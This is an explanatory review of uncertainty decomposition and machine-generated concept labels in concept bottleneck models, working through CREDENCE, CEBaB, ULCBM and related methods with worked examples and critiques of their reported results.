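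*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a line from a restaurant review, "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might give a 60% probability that the writer is positive about the service. It may have seen too few hedges like "I suppose" in training, which is epistemic uncertainty. Or the sentence may be so ambivalent that careful readers would disagree about it, which is aleatoric uncertainty and would remain however much data the model had.

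A follow-up paper by Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, makes this precise. Let p* be the answers that a very large group of competent readers would give, and p the model's prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of p*, and epistemic uncertainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p*, which is zero when the two match. In bits, the waiter sentence could give either of these results:

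| Situation | Readers who say "positive" | Model's probability | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers disagree, and the model knows it | 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0 |
| Readers agree, but the model has not learned the phrase | 100% | 60% | 0 | 0.74 |

The model's probability is the same in both rows, so no calculation that uses only this probability can separate them.

### Five heads and one extra output

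CREDENCE passes the text through a pretrained language network, the encoder, whose weights stay fixed. Five small concept predictors, called heads, then each give a probability for every concept. The heads differ in how many trainable weights they have, what share of their inputs they randomly drop during training, and how they summarise the words of the text. They should therefore disagree where the training data leave the answer uncertain.

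For each concept, the model then computes three things:

1. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form an interval.
2. The variance of the five probabilities is the epistemic uncertainty.
3. A separate output, which also reads the encoded text, gives the aleatoric uncertainty. During training it learns to predict whether people marked the concept as unclear, so in use it needs no human labels.

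If the five heads score the waiter's service 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the mean is 0.6, the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8, and the variance is 0.02. If all five give 0.6, the mean is the same but the variance is zero. A linear class predictor uses the means to predict whether the review is negative, neutral or positive.

Because the heads share an encoder, CREDENCE takes only 1.4 times as long to run as a standard model, while five separate models take five times as long. The interval is not a confidence interval, because nothing guarantees that it contains the right probability, and its average width grows from 0.11 with five heads to 0.20 with twenty.

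### From concept intervals to class scores

Write wₖ for the weight of concept k in the score of a class, b for a constant, and [lₖ, uₖ] for the concept's interval. A concept with a positive weight lowers the score most when its probability is as low as possible, and a concept with a negative weight when its probability is as high as possible. The lowest and highest scores are therefore

lowest = Σ(wₖ > 0) wₖlₖ + Σ(wₖ < 0) wₖuₖ + b

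highest = Σ(wₖ > 0) wₖuₖ + Σ(wₖ < 0) wₖlₖ + b.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the score for a positive review is

s = 3 × good food − 2 × rude service − 0.5,

and that the intervals are 0.7 to 0.9 for good food and 0.2 to 0.6 for rude service. The lowest score is 2.1 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the highest is 2.7 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.8. With the logistic function, the probability of a positive review is between 60% and 86%, so the prediction is positive throughout. If the interval for rude service reached up to 0.9, the lowest score would be −0.2, or 45%, and the heads' disagreement could change the answer. Unlike the variance alone, these bounds take account of how much a concept matters.

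The bounds can be much wider than the heads' disagreement, because they combine the most extreme value of each concept even if no head gave that combination. One head might give 0.7 for good food and 0.2 for rude service, and another 0.9 and 0.6. Their scores are 1.2 and 1.0, but the bounds are 0.4 and 1.8. With a hundred concepts, the bounds could become too wide to be useful. In its main results, CREDENCE predicts from the means and uses the two uncertainties to decide what to do next.

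### Tracking errors and disagreement

The main tests use CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews with four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities put the reviews in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. CREDENCE's encoder here is RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters.

| Method | Task accuracy | Epistemic uncertainty and errors | Aleatoric uncertainty and human "unknown" answers |
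|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 70.4% | 0.121 | 0.298 |
| Probabilistic model (ProbCBM) | 70.6% | 0.156 | 0.341 |
| Ensemble of five concept bottleneck models | 71.0% | 0.189 | 0.356 |
| CREDENCE without disagreement labels | 71.2% | 0.279 | 0.523 |
| CREDENCE | 71.6% | 0.287 | 0.785 |

The first correlation is better than the ensemble's but still modest, as Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on the heads being configured differently. Five identically configured heads reached only 0.087, compared with 0.287 for five varied heads. Increasing the number of varied heads to twenty raised the correlation only to 0.318. The same appendix lists a correlation of 0.052 for a single head, but a single head has no variance to correlate, so the calculation must differ from the published definition.

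*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a proof by Tomov and colleagues that an ensemble's disagreement is guaranteed to correlate with epistemic uncertainty only when the inputs have no ambiguity. This is a theoretical reason for caution about CREDENCE, which relies on such disagreement for text that is often ambiguous.

The second correlation compares a model that trained on the "unknown" answers with models that did not. When the team removed the extra output, the correlation fell to 0.356, the same as the ensemble's. The fairer comparison with the ensemble is therefore 0.523, which CREDENCE reached without these labels. For that version, the extra output σ learns from the loss

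(p − c)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²,

where c is the recorded concept value. This is smallest when σ² equals the typical squared error, so the output learns how wrong the concept predictions tend to be for similar texts. That error includes anything the heads have failed to learn, which makes σ a mixture of the two kinds of uncertainty.

CREDENCE did less well on other data. The two correlations were 0.267 and 0.445 on HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, and only 0.071 and 0.198 on GoEmotions, where the model must recognise 28 emotions.

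### What "unknown" means in CEBaB

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) started with 2,299 real reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote them to change one aspect, for example from good food to bad food, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each aspect as positive, negative or "can't tell", and five rated the whole review from one to five stars.

"Can't tell", which the dataset records as "unknown", means that the review does not express a view of that aspect. If a review never mentions noise, all five workers can choose "can't tell". But CREDENCE's aleatoric output learned to predict "unknown" labels, and the 0.785 is its correlation with the share of workers who chose them. Much of that correlation may come from detecting that a review doesn't mention an aspect.

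The published counts support this reading. In the table, "no majority" is the share of labelled texts for which no answer got at least three of the five votes.

| Concept | Majority chose "unknown" | "Unknown" share in the CREDENCE paper | No majority | CREDENCE's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 19% | 25% | 1.5% | 0.72 |
| Service | 32% | 45% | 1.5% | 0.78 |
| Ambiance | 47% | 63% | 1.9% | 0.81 |
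| Noise | 62% | 76% | 0.8% | 0.83 |

Mukherjee and colleagues treat "noise" as the most ambiguous concept, although workers reached a majority on it more often than on any other. The follow-up paper by Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues instead describes noise as the concept in the dataset with the most concentrated labels, and ambiance as the most subjective.

The "unknown" shares in the CREDENCE paper are also higher than the workers' votes imply. Counting texts with no label for an aspect as "unknown" would give 24%, 45%, 62% and 76%, which almost removes the difference. Some of what the model learned as ambiguity may therefore be missing data.

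CEBaB still contains real disagreement, because a three-to-two vote counts as a majority. When the team instead trained the output on the entropy of the votes, they reported a similar correlation of 0.756. But the standard test set excludes the most disputed reviews, those without a majority, because Abraham and colleagues put every group of related texts containing one into the training set.

### Four ways to route a review

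Splitting the reviews at the median of each uncertainty gives four groups, each with its own recommended response:

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Example | Accuracy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | "Best restaurant in the city!" | 78.8% | Automate |
| High | Low | "Lobster Mac & Cheese incredible. Service terrible." | 56.6% | Collect more training data |
| Low | High | "Disappointing." | 85.7% | Send to a person |
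| High | High | "Been there many times." | 65.3% | Abstain or escalate |

The simple average of the four accuracies is 71.6%, the same as the model's overall accuracy, so the groups are probably about equal in size. If so, the model was right on about 82% of the reviews with low epistemic uncertainty and 61% of those with high epistemic uncertainty. That difference is useful for deciding which predictions to accept.

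Accuracy was higher, not lower, when aleatoric uncertainty was high. The model was right on about 76% of the reviews it rated as ambiguous and 68% of the others. A company that wanted to automate as many correct answers as possible would do better to ignore the aleatoric score and accept every review in the half with low epistemic uncertainty. It would then automate twice as many reviews as it would by following the table, at 82% accuracy instead of 79%.

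Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the ambiguous reviews should go to a person because people may legitimately disagree about them, even when the model matches the majority. This makes sense for a sarcastic or culturally specific remark, and it could matter a great deal in moderating hate speech. The argument is weaker for "Disappointing.", which is plainly negative and doesn't mention food, service, ambiance or noise. The reviews with high aleatoric uncertainty average 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for the rest, which again suggests that a high score often reflects aspects the review doesn't mention.

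The team also did not add examples and retrain the model to test the advice to collect more data. The errors in that group often involve reviews that praise one aspect and criticise another. More examples might improve the heads, but a weighted sum of concepts could also be too simple to predict how a diner balances good food against bad service.

### Why did correcting ambiguous concepts help more?

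The most surprising result concerns interventions. The team replaced some predicted concepts with the recorded values, choosing either those with the highest epistemic uncertainty or those with the highest aleatoric uncertainty:

| Dataset | Gain from correcting concepts the heads disagreed on | Gain from correcting ambiguous concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.1 points | 19.1 points |
| CEBaB | 6.4 points | 18.7 points |
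| Average | 4.3 points | 18.9 points |

SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The team's explanation is that people tend to disagree about concepts that strongly influence the final label, while the heads disagree mostly about rare patterns that have little effect on it. They recommend spending a limited budget for human checks on the ambiguous concepts.

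CEBaB allows a rough check of this explanation, because its edited reviews show how much each aspect affects the overall rating. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the rating by an average of 1.84 stars, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. This order is the reverse of CREDENCE's order of ambiguity. The explanation could still hold within individual reviews, but it doesn't hold across the four concepts.

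Variance may be a poor guide to how far a correction will move a concept. If all five heads give 0.5, the variance is zero and the concept ranks last by epistemic uncertainty, although correcting it to 0 or 1 moves it by 0.5. If the heads range from 0.8 to 1, the variance is higher, but setting the concept to 1 moves its mean by only about 0.1. Ranking concepts by entropy instead, which would put the first concept at the top, could test this explanation. The team lists random choice as a third strategy but gives no results for it.

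The figures have more basic problems. The paper's table describes correcting the top five concepts, but CEBaB has only four. Correcting all four would give the same result in any order, so the gains of 6.4 and 18.7 points must come from correcting fewer concepts or from a different concept list. The appendix breaks the results down by run but doesn't settle which explanation is right. It also shows that the averages use two runs for SST-2 and one for CEBaB, too few to support the paper's claim that the gains from ambiguous concepts are unusually stable.

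None of the models in the main results could have gained 19.1 points on SST-2. Their accuracy was already between 88.6% and 91.2%, so even the worst of them would have reached 107.7%. The team may have used a weaker model for this test, but they don't report its accuracy before the corrections.

SST-2 also has no human concept labels. A language model supplied the values for its 20 concepts, and the "corrections" insert those values. A language model can probably classify a film review as positive or negative, and that classification may influence its concept labels. Part of any gain could then come from giving the class predictor another model's prediction of the answer. The dataset has no records of human disagreement either, so the aleatoric output could not have learned from people which concepts are ambiguous. The CEBaB result is therefore the only evidence here that involves human concept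 labels, and it comes from a single run with an unknown number of corrections.

### The correct value of a disputed concept

Even with human labels, it is unclear what a correction means when people disagree. Suppose three of five workers call the service in the waiter review positive and two choose "can't tell". The majority label is positive, so an intervention changes the model's 0.6 to 1. But if 60% of all readers would say "positive", 0.6 already accurately described how people read the sentence, and the correction makes it less accurate.

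The majority also depends on which readers were asked. If 60% of all readers favor one answer, a random panel of five has only a 68% chance of producing a majority for it, so another panel could easily make the opposite answer the accepted one.

A correction can still improve measured accuracy in such a case. The recorded rating also comes from crowdworkers, and if the same people labelled both the aspects and the whole review, a worker who took "I suppose" as a complaint probably gave fewer stars too. The correction would then give the model information about how these workers read the review. The text doesn't contain that information, and a single employee who checks the concept later can't supply it.

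Researchers could separate the two effects by taking the concept corrections from some workers and the overall ratings from others, using the anonymous worker IDs that Abraham and colleagues released with the data. They could also insert the share of workers who chose each answer instead of the majority answer. The intervention would then change nothing for a concept where the model already matches that share, which seems right for a sentence with no single correct reading.

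By contrast, when the review doesn't mention a concept, "unknown" is a correct answer, and a system should record it as one. Doing so doesn't require a panel or a debate about interpretation.

### Other ways to separate the two

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the entropy of an ensemble instead of adding an output. If M concept predictors give probabilities p₁ to p_M with mean p̄, then

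H(p̄) = (average of H(pₘ)) + (the rest).

The total uncertainty about a concept is the entropy of the predictors' mean prediction. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the rest is the epistemic part, which measures how much the predictors disagree. If five predictors all give the concept a probability of 0.6, the total is 0.97 bits, all of it aleatoric. If three give 1 and two give 0, the mean is still 0.6 and the total is still 0.97 bits, but all of it is epistemic.

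They also measure how this disagreement affects the final prediction. The program fixes one concept at its mean across the predictors and measures how much the epistemic uncertainty about the class falls. Fixing a concept that the class predictor does not use causes no fall, however much the predictors disagree about it.

In their bird experiments, five independently trained concept predictors gave the same yes-or-no answer 95.7% of the time on average. They could still be wrong when they agree, because all five can learn the same shortcut from CUB's species-level concept labels. Disagreement also doesn't always mean that the models have more to learn. On synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, joint models with a weak concept penalty classified almost perfectly, but accuracy fell to chance when the team paired one model's concept predictor with another's class predictor. Each model had apparently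 developed its own code for the classes. More training data might not remove such disagreement, although the formula counts it as epistemic.

Evidential methods try to get both kinds of uncertainty from one model by predicting amounts of evidence. For a yes-or-no concept, the model outputs two positive numbers, α for "present" and β for "absent". The probability that the concept is present is α/(α + β), and a common measure of missing evidence is 2/(α + β). With α = 3 and β = 2, the probability is 60% and the missing-evidence measure is 0.4. With α = 60 and β = 40, the probability is still 60%, but missing evidence falls to 0.02, so the remaining doubt looks like real ambiguity. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes evi-CEM, a concept embedding model that takes this approach. Gao and colleagues designed it mainly to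 improve concept predictions when few labels are available, by finding and correcting misaligned concepts. In the CEBaB tests, uncertainty estimates from a general evidential method without concepts had correlations of only 0.142 with errors and 0.287 with "unknown" answers.

These difficulties also arise in models that don't use concepts. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and found that none gave properly separate estimates of what the model has not learned and what is ambiguous in practice.

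Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues train a separate output for each kind of uncertainty. The epistemic output learns to predict the size of the concept errors, and the aleatoric output learns to predict the entropy of the workers' votes. Vote entropy is a better target than "unknown" because a unanimous vote has zero entropy. The two outputs share no trainable weights and read different projections of the encoded text, so training one can't change the other. On CEBaB, the correlation between the two uncertainties was 0.05, compared with 0.79 for an ordinary ensemble. The aleatoric output's correlation with vote entropy was 0.74, and the epistemic output's correlation with errors was 0.35.

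Those results include an extra penalty that pushes the two outputs apart. Without it, the outputs were still only weakly correlated with each other (0.175), but the correlation with vote entropy fell to 0.361 and the correlation with errors fell almost to zero (0.018). Task accuracy also dropped from 82.3% to 58.6%, a drop so large that other settings probably changed too. Separate weights thus kept the outputs apart without making the epistemic one useful, and the researchers warn that separating the outputs does not guarantee that they are meaningful.

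A low correlation between the two uncertainties may not be the right goal. Unusual phrases can be both harder to learn and more open to interpretation, in which case accurate estimates of both uncertainties should rise together. When the team removed both the separate projections and the penalty in a test on 468 ambiguous questions, the correlation between the two uncertainties rose from 0.07 to 0.85, but the aleatoric output's correlation with the questions' measured ambiguity also rose, from 0.45 to 0.91.

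## Concept labels produced by language models

A language model supplied the concept labels for SST-2's film reviews because nobody had labelled the reviews by hand. Many newer concept bottleneck models get all their concept labels from other models for the same reason. Labelling CUB's 11,788 photographs by hand for 112 concepts takes about 1.3 million labels, and in medicine each label may need an expert. A language model can suggest concepts for any named class.

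### From a class name to a label

The usual pipeline has three steps:

1. A language model receives a prompt such as "List the most important features for recognizing something as a 'goldfish'". Its answers become the candidate concepts for that class.
2. A vision-language model looks for the candidates in each training photograph and gives each one a score or a yes-or-no label.
3. The concept predictor and the class predictor train on these labels as if people had supplied them.

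Three early systems differ mainly in the second step. LaBo, from *Language in a Bottle* (2022), passes CLIP's similarity scores for each picture and concept directly to the class predictor. Label-free CBM (2023), or LF-CBM, trains its own concept predictor to reproduce such scores. VLG-CBM (2024) instead uses Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text queries. The detector draws a box around each feature it finds and gives the box a confidence score, and VLG-CBM turns the high-confidence detections into yes-or-no labels.

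The first step can produce concepts that have nothing to do with birds or that no photograph could show. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* lists examples from the three systems' published concepts for CUB, including "a loud, harsh cry", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". The second step can fail even when the concept is sensible, so *Language in a Bottle* has people check separately whether a concept describes its class and whether it applies to the ten images that CLIP ranks highest for it.

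Another problem arises when the detector searches a photograph only for the concepts listed for that photograph's class. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, label images this way and record every other concept as absent. If "glossy black feathers" is on the crow's list but not the raven's, the concept is marked absent for every raven, even when the photograph shows such feathers, so the labels reveal the class even where they describe the image incorrectly.

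### A 21.8% match with the human labels

Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label CUB's existing 112 concepts for each bird species, so all photographs of a species got the same labels. They report that these labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. Yet a model trained on ChatGPT's labels identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for a model trained on the human labels.

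They don't define the agreement measure, but it is unlikely to be the plain share of matching labels. On CUB, marking every concept absent would match about 80% of the labels. If ChatGPT had assigned its "present" labels at random, it would have had to mark about 97% of concepts present for the match to fall to 21.8%.

A more plausible measure is overlap, the number of features marked as present on both lists divided by the number marked on at least one. A typical bird has 22 features on the human list. If ChatGPT also marks 22 and the two lists share 8, the overlap is 8/36, or 22%. The lists then differ on 28 of the 112 concepts, so plain agreement is 75%. On this reading, ChatGPT found roughly a third of each bird's features, about twice as many as random marking would.

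Perhaps 25% of ChatGPT's labels are wrong, which is still a high error rate, yet they lowered task accuracy by less than 6 points. Random flips lowered it by 24 points at a noise rate of only 20%.

### Why repeated errors cost so little accuracy

If a language model makes the same labeling error for every bird of a species, a concept bottleneck model can use that error to identify the species. For example, if ChatGPT wrongly labels every cardinal, which is a red bird, as having a blue crown, the bottleneck model learns to predict "blue crown" for cardinals and to treat it as evidence for that species. Random labeling errors differ from one cardinal to the next, so the model can't use them this way.

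ChatGPT's concept lists work as a code for the species only if they still differ from one species to another. Wrong lists can also be harder to learn than correct ones. If ten species have red crowns and ChatGPT misses four of them, the concept predictor can't reproduce the labels just by recognising red crowns. It has to tell the ten species apart, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

However, the explanation is false, and correcting the concept makes the prediction worse. Suppose "blue crown" counts towards cardinal as strongly as stripes counted towards zebra, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. If a person sees that the crown is red and sets the concept to 0, the probability of cardinal falls from 83% to 12%.

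Someone has to compare the concepts with the photographs to find the problem. Testing the model against more ChatGPT labels would not reveal it, because the concept predictor would score well on them. The predictor could also be confident about the blue crown, so a search for high-entropy concepts would miss it.

### Measurements with newer labelling models

In 2025, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared labels from three labellers with reference labels. Precision is the share of a labeller's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that it finds. Shapes3d contains computer-drawn scenes of simple coloured objects.

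| Labeller | Shapes3d precision / recall | CelebA precision / recall | CUB precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The high CUB figures should be read with some caution. The prompt for LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, began by naming the class. LLaVA could therefore answer from what a species usually looks like without using the photograph, and such answers would tend to match CUB's labels, which are assigned by species. If Grounding DINO searched only for the features on the true species' list, it could rarely have marked an absent feature as present. That would also explain why it did so much worse on the other two datasets, where the class gives little indication of which concepts apply. The CLIP row comes from a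 separate classifier for each concept, trained on CLIP's image features, so it doesn't measure the raw similarity scores that LaBo and LF-CBM use.

The LLaVA version was small, and the paper expects larger models to label better at a higher cost.

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) examined the models that result from such labels. They gave every system the same 112 concepts on CUB. F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1, and a calibration error of 0 is best.

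| Model | Species F1 | Concept F1 | Concept AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all human labels | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Standard, 340 labelled photographs | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| LaBo | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LF-CBM | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| VH-CBM, 340 labelled photographs | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

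LF-CBM classified species almost as well as the model with human labels, although its concept scores ranked photographs slightly worse than guessing. On CelebA, where the task was to predict gender, it had a task F1 of 0.99 and a concept AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.96 and 0.93 for the model with human labels. The labellers also did poorly on specialist images such as photographs of skin lesions, where VLG-CBM's concept AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing.

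A model can make accurate predictions from poor concepts because a linear class predictor can recover the image features from a meaningless concept layer. If an image network outputs two useful numbers, a and b, and two badly named concepts have the scores a + b and a − b, then half the sum of the scores is a and half their difference is b, so no information is lost. The features can be recovered from almost any random mixture if there are at least as many concepts as image features. Shi and colleagues limit this by counting only the few concepts that contribute most to each prediction. With five concepts per prediction, their model averaged 71.1% over four benchmarks, 2.5 points more than VLG-CBM.

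VH-CBM, the last row of the table, is Debole and colleagues' own method. It uses a large pretrained image network to measure how similar photographs are, then spreads a few human labels from each photograph to its neighbours. The method for spreading them, a Gaussian process, gives two photographs with feature vectors z and z′ a similarity proportional to

exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²).

The program fits the length ρ to the data. With ρ = 1, the similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3, so a photograph far from every labelled example gets an uncertain prediction. These uncertainties determine which concepts a person should label next.

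The CUB result probably overstates the method's performance. A random sample of 340 training photographs would include about 83% of the species, and one labelled photograph gives the concept list for its whole species. VH-CBM also used a stronger image network, DINOv3, than the standard model, which may explain why it identified species more accurately than a model with every human label. Its gains on CelebA, where each face has its own labels, were smaller but still clear. Concept AUC was 0.83 with 340 labelled faces, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the three systems without human labels.

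### When the reference labels are also in doubt

When a language model's label differs from a human one, the human label may be wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) studied class labels, not concepts, on difficult ImageNet photographs. GPT-4o agreed with the corrected human labels for about 34% of these images. Annotators then reviewed each image with GPT-4o's answer among several unattributed suggestions, and agreement rose to 55%. They accepted its answer in about half the cases, either alone or alongside the earlier label. The suggestions may have influenced them, but the first round of human labels clearly contained mistakes.

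For text, *CURE* (2025) asked seven people to rate GPT-4o's concept labels for accuracy. The agreement rate, based on ratings above the middle of a five-point scale, was 100% for Yelp reviews and 70% for IMDB film reviews. These figures are rough because they are based on only ten labels from each source.

When systems use different concept lists, there is no common set of correct labels for comparing the systems. For *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people which of two explanations for the same image was more useful. The explanations came from LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and a newer system, CBM-Suite. Three people judged each of 900 pairs. All three agreed on only 31.4% of the pairs, and there was no majority on 12.1%.

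A panel of five vision-language models then scored the same explanations from 1 to 9. Their summed scores matched 70.7% of the clear human preferences, compared with 50% for a random ranking and 63.3% for the best single model. This could make new systems easier to compare. But an explanation can look useful and still be false, and the judges were given the correct class, so they might score a plausible list of typical features highly even if some were missing from the photograph.

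### ULCBM: choosing a cut-off for the detector

Most of these pipelines treat machine-made labels as certain once accepted. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to set the cut-off for accepting labels with a mathematical guarantee. Their method, ULCBM, uses GPT-3 to propose concepts and Grounding DINO to search each image for the concepts on its class's list. It accepts a concept if the detector's confidence is at least 1 − λ, so it accepts more concepts when λ is larger.

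Write C for the accepted concepts in an image and S for all the candidates of its class. Three losses, which mostly lie between 0 and 1, measure the quality of C:

- Discriminability loss is 1 − (total similarity of the image to the concepts in C) / (total similarity of the image to all other classes' concepts). The similarity is 1 plus the cosine between the image's vector and the concept's.
- Coverage loss is the average distance from each concept in S to the nearest concept in C. The distance compares the meanings of the two phrases, using (1 − cosine)/2.
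- Diversity loss is 1 − (sum of the distances between all pairs in C) / (sum of the distances between all pairs in S).

An empty C gets a loss of 1 on all three, and a C with a single concept gets a diversity loss of 1.

The user picks a limit α for each loss. ULCBM then finds the smallest λ that respects the limit, using conformal risk control, a relative of the conformal prediction that CLPC uses. It sets aside N calibration images, computes their average loss R(λ) for different values of λ, and chooses

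λ̂ = the smallest λ with R(λ) ≤ α − (1 − α)/N.

The subtracted term allows for the next image, whose loss nobody knows yet. The formula is a rearrangement of

(N × R(λ) + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ α,

which adds one imaginary image with the worst possible loss, 1, to the calibration set. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, so that any of them could equally well have been the new one, its expected loss is then at most α.

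Suppose that α is 0.2 for the coverage loss and that there are 100 calibration images. The limit is 0.2 − 0.8/100 = 0.192. With these invented averages, ULCBM would choose λ = 0.7:

| λ | Lowest confidence accepted | Average coverage loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

With only 20 calibration images, the limit would be 0.16 and λ would have to rise to 0.8. ULCBM repeats the calculation for the other two losses and applies the largest of the three λ values to every image.

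Some concepts then have very few accepted examples. To create more, the program cuts out the detected region from one training image, resizes it, and pastes it into another image of a class that has the concept. It avoids covering any other accepted concept and changes the pasted concept's label to "present". This gives the concept predictor more training examples, but the program could paste a bird's crown into the sky beside the bird. If the detector had boxed the wrong region, pasting it would also repeat the error in another image.

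### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits three average losses, none of which measures whether a label is true. Adding a concept to C, right or wrong, never raises any of these losses. The discriminability and diversity losses fall because their sums grow, and the coverage loss can't rise because adding a concept never moves the nearest one further away. Conformal risk control relies on this property. As a result, a stricter limit makes ULCBM accept detections with lower confidence, which are presumably wrong more often.

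The coverage and diversity losses depend on the image only through the detector's choices. If ULCBM accepted every candidate for every photograph, both losses would be zero.

Li and Huai's limit of 0.2 on the diversity loss already comes close to requiring this. Suppose a class has ten candidates, all equally different from one another, which form 45 pairs. Accepting nine keeps 36 pairs, for a loss of 0.2, while accepting eight keeps 28, for a loss of 0.38. ULCBM would therefore have to accept about nine in ten candidates on average, although many photographs hide more than a tenth of the bird. The labels would be close to a fixed list for each class, much like ChatGPT's labels for CUB.

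ULCBM drops a concept only if the detector's confidence is below a common cut-off, and the discriminability and diversity losses affect only where that cut-off lies. Under the published formulas, then, neither loss can reject a particular concept, although Li and Huai give an example in which the discriminability criterion rejects the incorrect concept "yellow eyes" and the diversity criterion removes the redundant "dark grey plumage".

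The reported discriminability losses are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Li and Huai report a loss of 0.68 for CIFAR-10, below their limit of 0.7. If all ten classes have equally long lists, the nine other classes have nine times as many concepts as the true one. Even if ULCBM accepts the whole list, a loss of 0.68 requires the image to be about 2.9 times as similar to the true class's concepts as to the others. The formula adds 1 to every cosine, so cosines of 0.3 and 0.2 give a ratio of only 1.3/1.2, or 1.08, and a loss of 0.88. With CUB's 200 classes, the same cosines would give a loss of about 0.99. The experiments may have used a different formula from the printed one.

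If no λ meets the limit, ULCBM sets λ to 1 and accepts every detection. The loss can still be above α, so the theorem also assumes that the limit is achievable.

Li and Huai checked the guarantee by measuring the losses on the calibration images. ULCBM had chosen λ to keep the losses low on those same images, so any achievable limit was almost certain to pass the test. The guarantee also covers only the detector's labels for images whose class is already known. In use, ULCBM's trained concept predictor gets a photograph without a class name, and its errors have no guaranteed limit.

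Conformal risk control could provide a guarantee about the truth of the concept labels if people checked the calibration labels. A suitable loss would be the number of wrongly accepted concepts divided by the number of candidates. This loss rises as λ grows, so the program would search for the largest safe λ instead of the smallest. Checking the calibration labels would take far less human work than labelling the whole dataset.

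### ULCBM's accuracy

| Model | CUB task accuracy | Accuracy on the worst species |
|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 63.4% | 16.7% |
| VLG-CBM | 74.4% | 20.0% |
| ULCBM | 75.5% | 25.0% |

ULCBM leads VLG-CBM by only 1.1 points overall. Li and Huai credit its 5-point lead on the worst species to the pasted patches, because ULCBM without them scored 20.0%, the same as VLG-CBM. But CUB averages 29 test photographs per species, so 5 points is only one or two photographs of a single species. The results are, however, averages over ten runs.

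These figures are also weak evidence about the quality of the concepts. ULCBM trains its two predictors jointly, which allows leakage, and Li and Huai did not compare its concept labels with CUB's human ones. They instead reported concept compliance accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly while meeting all three loss limits. With ten concepts per prediction, this was 75% for ULCBM, 67% for VLG-CBM and 69% for LaBo. Under the same settings, this share can't be higher than task accuracy, but LaBo's 69% is above its task accuracy of 63.4%, so the two tests must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

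### Mixing human and machine labels

C3M, a method for text from Tan, Cheng and colleagues' *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)*, combines human concept labels with labels from ChatGPT. It starts with a small set of reviews that people have labelled for concepts such as food and service. Given some of these reviews as examples, ChatGPT proposes more concepts and labels all the concepts in both this set and a larger unlabelled one.

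Training on everything at once would give a wrong ChatGPT label as much influence as a human one. C3M therefore blends pairs of reviews. It takes the first review, i, from the set with human labels and the second, j, from all the data, and trains on

- the text representation m zᵢ + (1 − m) zⱼ
- the concept labels m cᵢ + (1 − m) cⱼ
- the class labels m yᵢ + (1 − m) yⱼ.

The program draws m at random but never below 0.5, so the review from the human-labelled set always has at least half the weight. For example, if m is 0.8 and a person marked that review as praising the food while ChatGPT marked the other as not praising it, the blended label is 0.8. If ChatGPT was wrong, its mistake shifts the label by only 0.2. Labels for the review from the human-labelled set can still contain errors, because ChatGPT labelled the added concepts there too.

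On the CEBaB restaurant reviews with BERT, an older language model, blending raised concept accuracy from 68.2% to 70.6%. The same table lists a rise in task accuracy from 77.4% to 94.4%, compared with 80.5% for ordinary BERT. A 2.4-point gain in concept accuracy seems too small to explain that rise. The abstract labels this table "conceptual", and some of its entries for different datasets are identical, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size. Tan and colleagues also report that blending made the models more robust to wrong corrections by users.

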